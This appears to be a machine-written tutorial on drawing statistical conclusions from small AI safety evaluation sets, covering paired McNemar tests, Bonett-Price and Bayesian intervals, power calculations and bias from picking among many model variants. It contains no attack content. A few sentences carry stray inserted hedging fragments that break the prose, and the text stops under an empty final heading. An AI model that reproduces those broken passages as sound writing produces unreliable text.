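# Drawing valid conclusions from small safety evaluation sets across many model variants

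## What a small safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model behaves in a way its developer wants to prevent. The tester gives the model a set of items, scores each response and reports the failure rate, which is the share of items on which the model behaves unsafely. An item is one prompt or task together with its scoring rule. For example, an item might request a phishing email, and the model fails if it writes the email. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 published tests and found that 79% use the share of items passed or failed as their main or only measure.

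Labs use these numbers to choose between interventions, which are changes meant to make a model safer, such as a training method, a filter or a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's message). They usually want to know whether one intervention leaves fewer failures than another, and their evidence is usually a few hundred scored items.

Suppose a lab has 300 harmful requests and two models. Model A went through the lab's existing safety training, model B through a new version of it. A fails on 45 requests (15%) and B on 30 (10%). Item by item, the invented results look like this:

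| | B fails | B is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| A is safe | 12 | 243 | 255 |
| Total | 30 | 270 | 300 |

Both models fail on 18 items and neither fails on 243, so they get the same score on 261. On the other 39, called discordant items, only one model fails. A fails on 27 of these and B on 12.

The lab chose Model B from 40 variants, or scored versions of the model. It had tried the new training in 8 configurations, with different data and settings, and saved 5 checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training) from each. It ran all 40 variants on the same 300 requests and gave the name B to the one with the fewest failures. Choosing a variant this way tends to make its failure rate look lower than it is. Model development normally produces many versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "snapshots"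 from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and takes its results from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise.

How far a lab can act on a result like a third fewer failures depends first on what the 300 requests represent.

### Why the sets are small

Three hundred examples is an ordinary size for a safety evaluation. Anthropic's election-integrity test has 300 prompts that violate its usage policy and 300 benign ones. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a paper on a safety-training method, scores its models on at most 300 examples per benchmark, even when the benchmark has more.

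Safety evaluation sets are often small partly because deciding what counts as a failure is slow and expensive. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One had built a benchmark on mental health and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Getting usable labels took group training sessions, which were very hard to schedule, and then several rounds of annotation. Expert labels are expensive outside safety too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract.

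Even small tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, can take a lot of computation. Anthropic's test of malicious requests to its coding agent has 61 prompts, plus 61 permitted ones for comparison. Running each prompt 10 times takes 1,220 agent runs per model. Its test of influence campaigns, in which the model operates accounts on simulated social media for several simulated weeks, has only two scenarios, but Anthropic runs each eight times at three levels of difficulty. A lab with 40 variants has to repeat all these runs for each variant. Even a simpler test of 300 single prompts would require the lab to generate and score 12,000 responses.

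When a question is narrow, even fewer of a set's items apply to it. HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 400 items covering many subjects. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) counted 56 items on chemical or biological harm and 25 on harassment. Larger collections have the same problem. According to Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, SALAD-Bench has 21,318 prompts and AirBench has 5,694, but AirBench's cover 314 risk categories, or about 18 prompts per category. The table gives the sizes of some sets in current use, three of them taken from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

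| Set | Items | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding-agent requests | 61 | malware, attack code, covert monitoring software | Anthropic |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | short, obviously unsafe prompts | Shaik and colleagues |
| Malicious computer-use tasks | 112 | surveillance, harmful content, scaled abuse | Anthropic |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | direct harmful requests | Kaur |
| HarmBench | 400 | harmful requests, some inside longer scenarios | Kaur |
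| AdvBench | 520 | direct harmful requests | Kaur |

A set can also provide less information than its number of items suggests. Stewart and colleagues found that the 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, had mean pass rates between 92% and 94% on three of its refusal tests, including SimpleSafetyTests. A comparison of two strong models on such a set depends on the few items that at least one of them fails.

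### These items, or all items like them

"Model B fails 10% of the time" can describe these 300 requests or harmful requests of this kind in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formalize this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. They call performance on the fixed set *benchmark accuracy*, and performance on all potential items similar to those in the set *generalized accuracy*. For a safety test, the failure rate is one minus the accuracy in either sense.

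The 30 failures in 300 requests estimate both the failure rate on these exact requests and the rate on all requests of the same kind, but with different uncertainty. For these exact requests, the uncertainty comes only from the model's own variation, since a language model can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. If the model always gave the same answers, its failure rate on the set would be exactly 10%, with no sampling error. The estimate of the wider rate also depends on which requests were chosen, because another 300 of the same kind could have produced a different count.

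NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for accuracy on the fixed items, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed items but not on the wider population. The usual textbook error bar, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of items, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for accuracy on the fixed items.

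The fixed target is right when the specific items matter. For example, a lab may want to check that none of the prompts behind past incidents still works, or it may have promised a certain score on a named public benchmark. To claim that B is *safer* than A, the lab needs the wider target and has to accept the wider intervals, because users will not type in its 300 requests word for word.

Generalizing from a small safety evaluation to similar items requires an assumption about where the items came from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that they are random draws from an infinite, unseen population of questions. In practice, people write the items or generate them from templates rather than drawing them at random, so the population is whatever that process would have gone on to produce. Without this assumption, an evaluator has no grounds for conclusions about requests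 outside the set. Most evaluators reasonably accept it, but their conclusions then apply only to items the same process would produce.

### What the items leave out

Adding items makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change what is being estimated. Kaur describes an extreme case in which all of a model's harmful behaviour lies in one region of possible requests. The test's method of producing items almost never reaches that region, but real users almost always do. The model then passes the test at practically any number of items and fails in use. A clean result limits the harm rate only for requests like those in the test. To draw conclusions about deployment, the lab needs a further assumption about how test requests relate to real ones, which it cannot get from the test data.

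Anthropic's results show how much the kind of test item matters. On single prompts about suicide and self-harm, its September 2026 model, without a system prompt, gave harmless responses 99.3% of the time. In longer simulated conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately in 60% (±14 points). The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a conversation counts as appropriate only if the model behaves well throughout. Still, a lab that tested only single prompts could have added many more of them without finding the problem.

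Published sets do look different from everyday use. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries, on a measure of similarity in meaning. The benchmark prompts scored 0.19 against one another and 0.055 against the queries. I would be careful with this, one might say, because

 the queries are a sample of ordinary use, and real attackers may well write the way the benchmarks do. Kaur makes the same reservation, and knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would settle it.

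Limited coverage is a problem across the field. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% test only risks their developers had defined in advance. Rankings also vary between test suites. Shaik and colleagues ran 26 small models, none above 4 billion parameters, through five suites and found that a model near the top of one could rank much lower on another.

Even a single set can measure several behaviours. Stewart and colleagues found that a statistical model predicts which HarmBench items each language model passes better when it gives each language model three refusal abilities instead of one. The three abilities cover direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. The prediction error on held-back responses was 0.322 for the best single-ability model and 0.258 for the three-ability model. B's 15 fewer failures could therefore all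 come from one type of request, in which case B would not refuse more reliably on the others.

A plain failure rate also gives each item equal weight, even though users send some kinds of request far more often than others. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by how common such requests are in real conversations. For an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, they list a 2.2% failure rate on self-harm requests, which make up 0.05% of queries, and 15.2% on sexual content, which makes up 5.93%. This gives about one failure per 90,000 queries for self-harm and one per 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its own inputs.) The failure rate for sexual content is about seven times that for self-harm, but the expected number of failures per query is about 800 times as high. An intervention could therefore lower the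 failure rate on a test set and still cause more failures in use, if it helped with rare requests and hurt with common ones.

### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

Even if the 300 requests represent the risk the lab cares about, the results still depend partly on chance. Many comparisons of models ignore this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

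The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a failure rate $p$ on $n$ independent items, Miller and Bowyer and colleagues both give the formula

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of model A's failure rate is the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 / 300, or about 0.021. On a fresh set of 300 similar requests, A's failure rate would typically differ from its long-run value by about two percentage points.

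A confidence interval turns this into a range. If the evaluation were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, which gives 11.0% to 19.0% for A and 6.6% to 13.4% for B. The overlap between these ranges does not settle whether the models differ. Because both models answered the same requests, a paired test can compare them item by item.

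The simple interval works poorly on small sets and for rates near zero, where safety results tend to lie. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, which for A runs from 11.4% to 19.5%. The correction is slight at 300 items and a 15% failure rate, but it matters more for rates near 0% or 100%. On the 300 violating election prompts, Anthropic reports a harmless rate of 99.67% ± 0.66% for Mythos 5.1, a range that extends above 100%. For Claude Opus 5 it reports 100% with no margin, because the simple formula gives a standard error of zero when there are no failures. Zero failures in 300 independent items are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence.

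A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference. If a comparison of models A and B gave a p-value of 0.03, then two equally safe models would show a gap at least this large in about 3 of 100 repetitions. People often misread this as a 3% chance that A and B are equally safe. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

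Power is the chance that a test detects a true difference of a given size. It rises with the number of items and the size of the difference. For example, a lab that wants to replace an expensive filter with a cheap one may test both on 100 prompts, find no significant difference, and conclude that the cheap one is just as safe. If the test had 30% power to detect an increase in failures large enough to matter to the lab, it would miss that increase seven times out of ten.

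## Testing two models on the same items

The separate 95% intervals for models A and B don't account for both models having answered the same 300 requests. Comparing the models request by request is more precise, in this case by enough to change the conclusion.

The lab picked B from 40 variants, which weakens the evidence. But the simple two-model test has to come first, so we assume for now that the lab trained only A and B and decided, before seeing any results, to compare them.

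### Why pairing helps

Some requests are hard for almost any model to handle safely, such as a request for malware that looks like routine administration code. If a shared set happens to contain many of these, A and B both fail more often, but the difference between their failure rates changes much less than either rate does. If each model had answered a separate set, one set could have been harder by chance, and the measured difference would partly reflect that.

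To put a number on this, let $a$ be 1 if A fails on an item and 0 if it is safe, and let $b$ be the same for B. The average of $a - b$ over the items is the difference in failure rates. Its precision depends on the variance of $a - b$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a-b) = E\left[\big((a-p_A)-(b-p_B)\big)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)$$

Multiplying out the square gives the two separate variances and a cross term, the covariance. For pass/fail scores the covariance is the share of items on which both models fail, minus the share one would expect if their failures were unrelated:

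$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) = p_{\text{both}} - p_A\,p_B$$

If A's and B's failures were unrelated, the two models would fail together on about 4.5 of the 300 requests (0.15 × 0.10 × 300). They fail together on 18, so the covariance is 0.06 − 0.015 = 0.045.

An unpaired test leaves out the covariance. It adds A's variance (0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275) to B's (0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09), divides by 300 and takes the square root, which gives a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The difference of 5 points is 1.86 standard errors from zero, for a p-value of about 0.063. The 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points and includes zero.

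The paired calculation subtracts twice the covariance, so the variance falls from 0.2175 to 0.1275 and the standard error falls to 2.1 points. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 9 points. To get the same precision without pairing, the lab would need about 512 requests for each model instead of 300.

Miller gives an equivalent formula that needs only the two standard errors and the correlation $r$ between the models' scores, which is 0.42 for A and B:

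$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

When the two models' scores have equal variances, pairing removes a share of the variance equal to their correlation, $r$. (Miller reports a reduction of one third for an example with a correlation of 0.5, but the example's stated variances and covariance give one half.) Two models from the same lab usually share much of their training, so their scores are very likely to be positively correlated. Pairing requires no extra runs, since the lab has already run both models on every item. But the lab needs to keep the item-level results, because the correlation can't be calculated from the two totals.

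Pairing cancels only the variation that models A and B share, so B's own run-to-run variation remains in the difference between their scores.

### McNemar's test

The standard paired test for pass/fail scores is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant items, which one model passes and the other fails. Items that both models fail add equally to both failure rates, so the rates are equal exactly when "only A fails" is as likely as "only B fails".

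If the models were equally safe, each discordant item would be like a fair coin toss, equally likely to be a failure by A or by B. The lab has 39 discordant items, and B fails on 12 of them. The chance of 12 or fewer heads in 39 fair tosses is 0.0119. The test doubles this figure because a gap of the same size in A's favour would have been just as surprising, which gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.024.

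McNemar's test ignores the 261 requests on which the models got the same score because they give no information about which model is safer. They do affect the size of the difference, however. Suppose the lab had found the same 27 and 12 discordant items in a set of 3,000 requests. The p-value would still be 0.024, but the difference in failure rates would be half a point instead of 5 points. A report should therefore give the difference and its interval alongside a McNemar p-value.

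The totals alone can hide very different results. A's 45 failures and B's 30 are compatible with anything from complete overlap, where A also fails on every request that B fails on, to no overlap at all:

| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Exact p-value | Approximate 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 0 | 0.00006 | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| 18 | 27 | 12 | 0.024 | 1.0 to 9.0 |
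| 0 | 45 | 30 | 0.11 | −0.6 to 10.6 |

The middle row is the lab's actual result. In the bottom row, the models fail on entirely different requests, so the covariance is negative and the paired interval is slightly wider than the unpaired one. A lab that saw this pattern would also learn that the new training had fixed 45 failures and introduced 30 others.

Several versions of the test are in use. The oldest compares

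$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B}$$

with a chi-squared distribution, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the items on which only A or only B fails. Here it is 225/39 = 5.77, with a p-value of 0.016. This is an approximation, and it becomes unreliable when there are few discordant items. A common correction subtracts 1 from the gap before squaring, which gives 0.025, close to the exact value.

The exact test is strict because counts are whole numbers. With 39 discordant items, a split of 26 to 13 gives a p-value of 0.053, a split of 27 to 12 gives 0.024, and no split gives a value in between. A lab that uses a significance threshold of 0.05 will therefore raise a false alarm in only 2.4% of such comparisons between equally safe models, instead of the 5% it accepted, and will miss some real differences as a result.

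The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which gives a p-value of 0.017 for A and B. A 26-to-13 split would also be significant, at 0.038, so the false-alarm rate with 39 discordant items is 5.3%. Mid-p gives up the strict guarantee in exchange for a false-alarm rate closer to the intended one. Either version is defensible if the lab chooses it before seeing the results.

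The exact test's strictness matters most when both models are already very safe. If A fails on five requests and B on none, the exact p-value is 0.0625 and the mid-p value is 0.031, however many items the set contains. An exact p-value below 0.05 requires at least six discordant items, and if there are only six, they must all favor the same model.

### A published comparison on 221 items

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) includes a test with the same gap as the lab's but a different outcome. The paper presents a method for choosing among a model's possible answers, which picks the most helpful mix of answers whose total estimated risk stays under a limit. One of its tests is HHH, a set of 221 multiple-choice items on helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, scored by the share of correct choices.

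With the model Llama-2-13B, the new method scored 69.2%. A simpler rule, which picks the option that the model rates most likely to be correct, scored 75.1%. The new method alone was right on 23 items and the simpler rule alone on 38. The gap is 15 items, the same as between A and B, but the p-value is 0.072 instead of 0.024. The two selection rules disagreed on 61 items where A and B disagreed on 39, and a lead of 15 is less surprising in 61 coin tosses than in 39. (The item counts and the accuracies don't quite match: the accuracies imply a gap of 13.)

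Nguyen and Tran-Thanh warn that many methods are statistically tied on a set this small, and they don't claim superiority on it. But they read the HHH results as evidence that their method doesn't reduce helpfulness, and a p-value of 0.072 can't support that conclusion. The 95% interval calculated from the item counts runs from a tiny advantage for the new method to a loss of almost 14 points. On a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, the new method was significantly worse than one of the other methods, with 31 items in its favour and 56 against (p = 0.0097). To show that an intervention does no harm, a lab has to decide how large a loss it could accept and then show that the interval excludes a loss of that size.

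The same paper also uses SafetyBench, a much larger test with 11,435 items. With the model GPT-OSS-20B, only the new method was right on 2,250 items, and only the simpler rule was right on 1,938. The difference is only 2.7 percentage points, less than half the difference on HHH, but the p-value is below 0.0001.

### Intervals for small sets

The interval of 1 to 9 points for A and B relies on the normal approximation, which treats the estimated difference as following a bell curve. This works well with 27 and 12 discordant items but can fail badly with fewer. If two models disagree on no items, the approximation gives a zero-width interval, which wrongly implies certainty that they are equally safe.

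The Bonett-Price interval, which Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published in 2012, repairs this with a small adjustment. It adds one to each of the two discordant counts and two to the number of items, then applies the usual formula:

$$\tilde p_A = \frac{n_A+1}{n+2}, \qquad \tilde p_B = \frac{n_B+1}{n+2}$$

$$(\tilde p_A - \tilde p_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p_A + \tilde p_B - (\tilde p_A - \tilde p_B)^2}{n+2}}$$

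For A and B, this gives an interval of 0.8 to 9.1 points, almost the same as before. For two models with no discordant items in 300, it gives about −0.9 to 0.9 points, which is much more sensible than an interval of zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals contain the true value by drawing true success rates at random and simulating evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. The 92.5% figure cited earlier, for nominal 95% intervals at 100 items, applies to a single model's score under the normal approximation. In a separate simulation of two models with correlated answers to the same items, the normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals also contained the true difference less often than they should have, and the shortfall was worst in the smallest sets.

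*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested more methods, using sets of 15 to 100 items. Some of the data were artificial, including cases designed so that nearly all the discordant items favoured one model. The rest were small random samples of real models' results on large benchmarks, with the full benchmark result used as a proxy for the truth.

Arawjo warns about the bootstrap, a popular way to compute intervals. The bootstrap draws items at random from the observed set, with repeats allowed, until it has a new set of the same size, then recomputes the difference. It repeats both steps thousands of times and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The table gives the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true difference between two models on pass/fail items.

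| Method | Artificial data, 15 items | Artificial data, 100 items | Worst artificial case | Real data, 15 items | Real data, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 1.0% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| Bayesian paired model | 98.6% | 95.7% | 89.0% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 91.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

The bootstrap fails because it only resamples the observed items. If a small set contains no discordant items, every resample also has none, and the interval shrinks to a single point. Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

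The bootstrap did better in the real-data columns, where it was already close to its nominal rate with 80 items sampled from ordinary benchmarks. The worst failures came from the lopsided artificial cases, but safety evaluations can resemble those cases because strong models fail rarely and an intervention that works will leave few items on which only the new model fails. For A against B, with 300 items and many discordant items in both directions, a bootstrap would give roughly the same range as the other methods, 1 to 9 points, and so would add nothing. Miller likewise considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages over many items.

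Arawjo's results support using mid-p for p-values. Across artificial pass/fail data with 20 to 100 items, the exact McNemar test raised false alarms in 1.0% of comparisons and mid-p in 1.9%, both well under the intended 5%. Mid-p detected 33.2% of the real differences and the exact test 28.4%. Mid-p's false-alarm rate reached 7.7% in the worst scenario, but each scenario had only 300 simulated comparisons, so a few scenarios would exceed 5% by chance. The signed-rank test, which is meant for graded scores, detected slightly more real differences than mid-p. Arawjo still preferred mid-p, partly because the signed-rank test disagreed with the Bonett-Price interval about three times as often. Such a disagreement, for example a p-value below 0.05 with an interval that includes zero, would confuse a report's readers.

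### The disagreement over Bayesian paired models

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible difference between the two models is before the data come in, and updates it with the results. This gives a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true difference, given the prior and the statistical model. It also gives the probability that B is safer than A, which a p-value does not.

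For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model whose three unknowns are the two success rates and a correlation. The prior treats all success rates as equally plausible and gives more weight to positive correlations. Their program draws 10,000 combinations of the three unknowns from the prior and weights each by how well it predicts the four cells of the paired table. In their simulations, all the non-Bayesian methods fell well short of their nominal coverage on small paired sets. They prefer this model to a Bayesian one that ignores the pairing because it gives narrower intervals. Arawjo instead recommends Bonett-Price, arguing that it has a better worst case, has a lower false-alarm rate and is faster to compute.

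The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. In the main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, the artificial data came from the same distributions that the Bayesian model uses as its prior, so a correctly computed Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average, almost by construction. They also tried data that didn't match the prior, and the Bayesian intervals still did at least as well as the normal approximation. But they report averages over many true values, whereas Arawjo gives weight to the single worst scenario. Worst-case coverage was 89.0% for the Bayesian model and 91.7% for Bonett-Price, a small gap.

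The choice of rivals matters as well. Bowyer and colleagues compared their model with the normal approximation and the bootstrap, and didn't test Bonett-Price. Their evidence that the Bayesian model beats the common methods can be right at the same time as Arawjo's evidence that a less common formula does as well or better. In Arawjo's own comparison, the Bayesian interval excluded zero for 24.4% of real differences and Bonett-Price for 20.4%, with false-alarm rates of 2.3% and 1.2%. On sets of this size I would call that a fair trade in either direction, if one may put it so: a

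 lab that most fears missing an improvement could reasonably choose the Bayesian interval. Speed is no reason to choose, since both methods take a few thousandths of a second at most.

A more serious objection is that the method of Bowyer and colleagues deteriorates beyond about 125 items, as Arawjo reports. In a separate comparison of p-values, the false-alarm rate of the Bayesian method for pass/fail data rose from 2.1% at 20 items to 9.4% at 100. The likely cause is that fewer of the program's 10,000 random combinations fit the results when there is more data. By a rough calculation, the draws for the table of A and B are equivalent to about a dozen useful ones, far too few to locate the ends of a 95% interval. Using more draws or choosing them better would fix this, so the problem lies in the program rather than in Bayesian statistics.

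A simpler Bayesian model avoids random draws from the prior. It places a uniform prior on the unknown shares of the four cells (both fail, only A fails, only B fails, neither fails). Bowyer and colleagues use the same kind of model for a different measure that depends on four counts. For A and B, it gives an interval of about 1 to 9 points and a 99.2% probability that B has the lower failure rate. With this prior, that probability is always one minus half the mid-p value when B has fewer failures.

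The 99.2% figure depends on the prior, which treats large differences between the models as quite plausible. A lab whose previous training changes mostly made little difference has reason to expect an improvement smaller than 5 points.

### Graded scores and missing item results

Many evaluations use graded scores, such as a harm rating from 1 to 5. To use McNemar's test, the lab would have to convert these scores to pass or fail, which loses information that two other paired tests keep.

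The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference between the two models' scores on each item and drops the items with no difference. It ranks the rest by the size of the difference, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks separately for the items that favour each model. If the models were equally good, the two sums would tend to be similar. A permutation test uses the average difference instead. For each item, it randomly either swaps the model labels or leaves them alone, then recomputes the average, and it repeats this process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. On pass/fail scores this amounts to the exact McNemar test, since swapping the labels matters only for items that only one model passes.

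On continuous scores, Arawjo found almost no difference between the two methods. Both raised false alarms in 4.8% of comparisons and detected 53.7% and 54.1% of real differences. An ordinary paired t-test did equally well.

The signed-rank test and a permutation test on the average can still give opposite impressions when a model has rare severe failures. Suppose a judge rates harm from 0 to 10, and model B scores one point lower than model A on 30 items, ten points higher on 5, and the same on the rest. The signed-rank test favours B (p < 0.01) because B is better on far more items and the test uses only the signs and ranks of the differences. But B's total harm score is 20 points higher, so its average is worse, although a permutation test on the average finds no significant difference. When rare severe failures are the main worry, a lab should test the average and look at the worst items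 separately.

| Scores | Test | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | mid-p McNemar, or exact McNemar where false alarms are costly | Bonett-Price, or the four-cell Bayesian model |
| Continuous, such as 0 to 1 | signed-rank, or permutation test on the average | t-interval on a transformed scale that respects the limits of the score |
| Ratings, such as 1 to 5 | signed-rank, or permutation test on the average | Bayesian normal model with a weak prior |
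| Totals only | unpaired test | unpaired interval |

The intervals for continuous scores and ratings are Arawjo's recommendations for sets below 100 items. With several hundred, the choice makes less difference.

The last row applies when another lab has published only its totals. Bowyer and colleagues offer a simple Bayesian method that estimates each model's rate separately and then compares them. For A and B, it gives about a 97% probability that B is safer, compared with 99.2% from the paired table. Because models' failures tend to overlap, an unpaired analysis of a shared set will usually understate the evidence for a difference.

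### Comparing two results against a baseline

Labs often test each new intervention against the same baseline and then compare which ones beat it significantly. If B does and A does not, that doesn't show that B beats A.

Suppose a lab tests a keyword filter and a classifier filter against a model with no filter. The classifier lowers the failure rate by 6 points and the keyword filter by 4, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. The p-values are 0.016 and 0.11, so only the classifier's effect is significant at the 0.05 level. But the filters differ by only 2 points. If that difference also has a standard error of 2.5 points, its p-value is 0.42, so the difference between the filters is not significant.

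Nguyen and Tran-Thanh don't make this mistake, but a reader of their HHH results easily could. With Llama-3.2-1B, picking the answer the model was most likely to write beat their method significantly (p = 0.0097). Picking the answer the model rated most likely to be correct also beat it, but not significantly (p = 0.198). These results don't show that the first rule is better than the second. The two rules are only 12 items apart by the test counts, and only 8 by the published accuracies. Even with a gap of 12, an exact test between them would give a p-value below 0.05 only if they disagreed on 30 items or fewer. In every HHH comparison that the paper tests, the two methods disagree on at least 58.

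The opposite mistake is to conclude that two interventions have similar effects because neither differs significantly from the baseline. If one lowers the failure rate by 4 points and the other raises it by 4, with a standard error of 2.5 points for each comparison, neither change is significant, but the interventions differ from each other by 8 points, with a p-value of about 0.001.

In both cases the lab should test the interventions directly against each other on the same items. The baseline cancels out, because B's improvement over the baseline minus A's improvement equals B's score minus A's. A lab that has run all its variants on one set already has the item-level results it needs.

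## How small a difference a few hundred items can detect

The paired test of A and B gave a p-value of 0.024. A lab planning such a test should ask beforehand how large a true difference must be for the test to detect it reliably. A set that can detect only large differences will miss most small improvements and most small deteriorations, and missing a deterioration is usually the more dangerous error in safety work.

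The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a test detects with a stated power, usually 80%. It depends on the number of items and on how often the two models get different scores on the same item.

### The sample-size formula

The difference in failure rates, $\delta$, is the average of $a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ again mark each model's failures with a 1. The square of $a - b$ is 1 on every discordant item and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is the share of discordant items, $p_d$. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

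$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) derives the same variance for testing whether a cheaper-to-run version of a model has lost accuracy. Since $\delta^2$ is usually tiny, precision depends almost entirely on $p_d$, the share of items on which the two models disagree. Two models that each fail on 30% of items but rarely disagree are easier to compare than two that each fail on 8% but on different items.

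For a p-value below 0.05, the observed difference has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them lie above $\delta - 0.84\,SE$. The test therefore has 80% power when $\delta - 0.84\,SE = 1.96\,SE$, or $\delta = 2.80\,SE$. Substituting the standard error and solving for $n$ gives the required number of items:

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(p_d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

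The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, before rounding. Solving for $\delta$ instead gives the minimum detectable difference:

$$\delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{7.85\,p_d}{n + 7.85}} \approx 2.80\sqrt{\frac{p_d}{n}}$$

A and B disagree on 13% of the 300 requests, so the minimum detectable difference is about 5.8 points. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. The lab would need about 400 requests to detect a true difference of 5 points and about 2,500 to detect one of 2 points.

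The lab's set was thus slightly too small to reliably detect a true difference of the size it observed. If B's true advantage is 5 points, about 68% of repetitions with fresh requests would give a significant result. By the normal approximation, an observed difference of about 4 points is enough for significance, so a result below 5.8 points can still be significant, but a true difference below 5.8 points won't reliably produce a significant result.

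The table gives the minimum detectable difference, in percentage points, for a single comparison at the 0.05 threshold.

| Share of discordant items | 100 items | 300 items | 500 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 13% | 9.7 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 12.1 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 14.8 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 4.8 |

The top left cell has no value because the formula gives 6.0 points, but two models that disagree on 5% of items can't differ by more than 5 points. With 100 items, they would disagree on about five, and a significant result on the exact test requires at least six disagreements.

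The other values are slightly too low for the exact McNemar test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) ran simulations with 500 items, setting the true difference so that the formula gave 80% power. Median power was 76% for the exact test and 79% for the mid-p version. A lab that has tried 40 variants needs a stricter significance threshold, which would raise all the values. Running each request several times can lower them.

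### Estimating the share of discordant items

A lab has to guess $p_d$ before it runs the test. Earlier results are usually the best guide, since the lab will often have scored similar models on similar items. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) checked this in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, using SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark with separate validation and test sets. Across pairs of submitted models, the rate of agreement on the validation set had a correlation of 0.99 with the rate of agreement on the test set.

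A lab with no earlier results can use published comparisons to get a rough range for the share of discordant items. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected item-level results on capability benchmarks for 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The median share of discordant items was 12%, close to the 13% for A and B, and the middle half of the comparisons ran from 6.4% to 22.5%. The share is often lower on a safety set that both models nearly always pass, since two models that each fail on 2% of items can disagree on at most 4%.

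In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed copies of the same model averaged 74.3% and 73.7% on 1,000 maths problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. At that rate of disagreement, 1,000 problems can reliably detect only differences of 3.7 points or more.

McNemar's test uses only items on which the models disagree, so Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping items that are unlikely to separate the models. They cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the items that separated the models. Trimming a safety test this way risks dropping requests that every past model refused. If a new training method then caused models to stop refusing one of those requests, the trimmed set would miss the change.

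### Two published calculations

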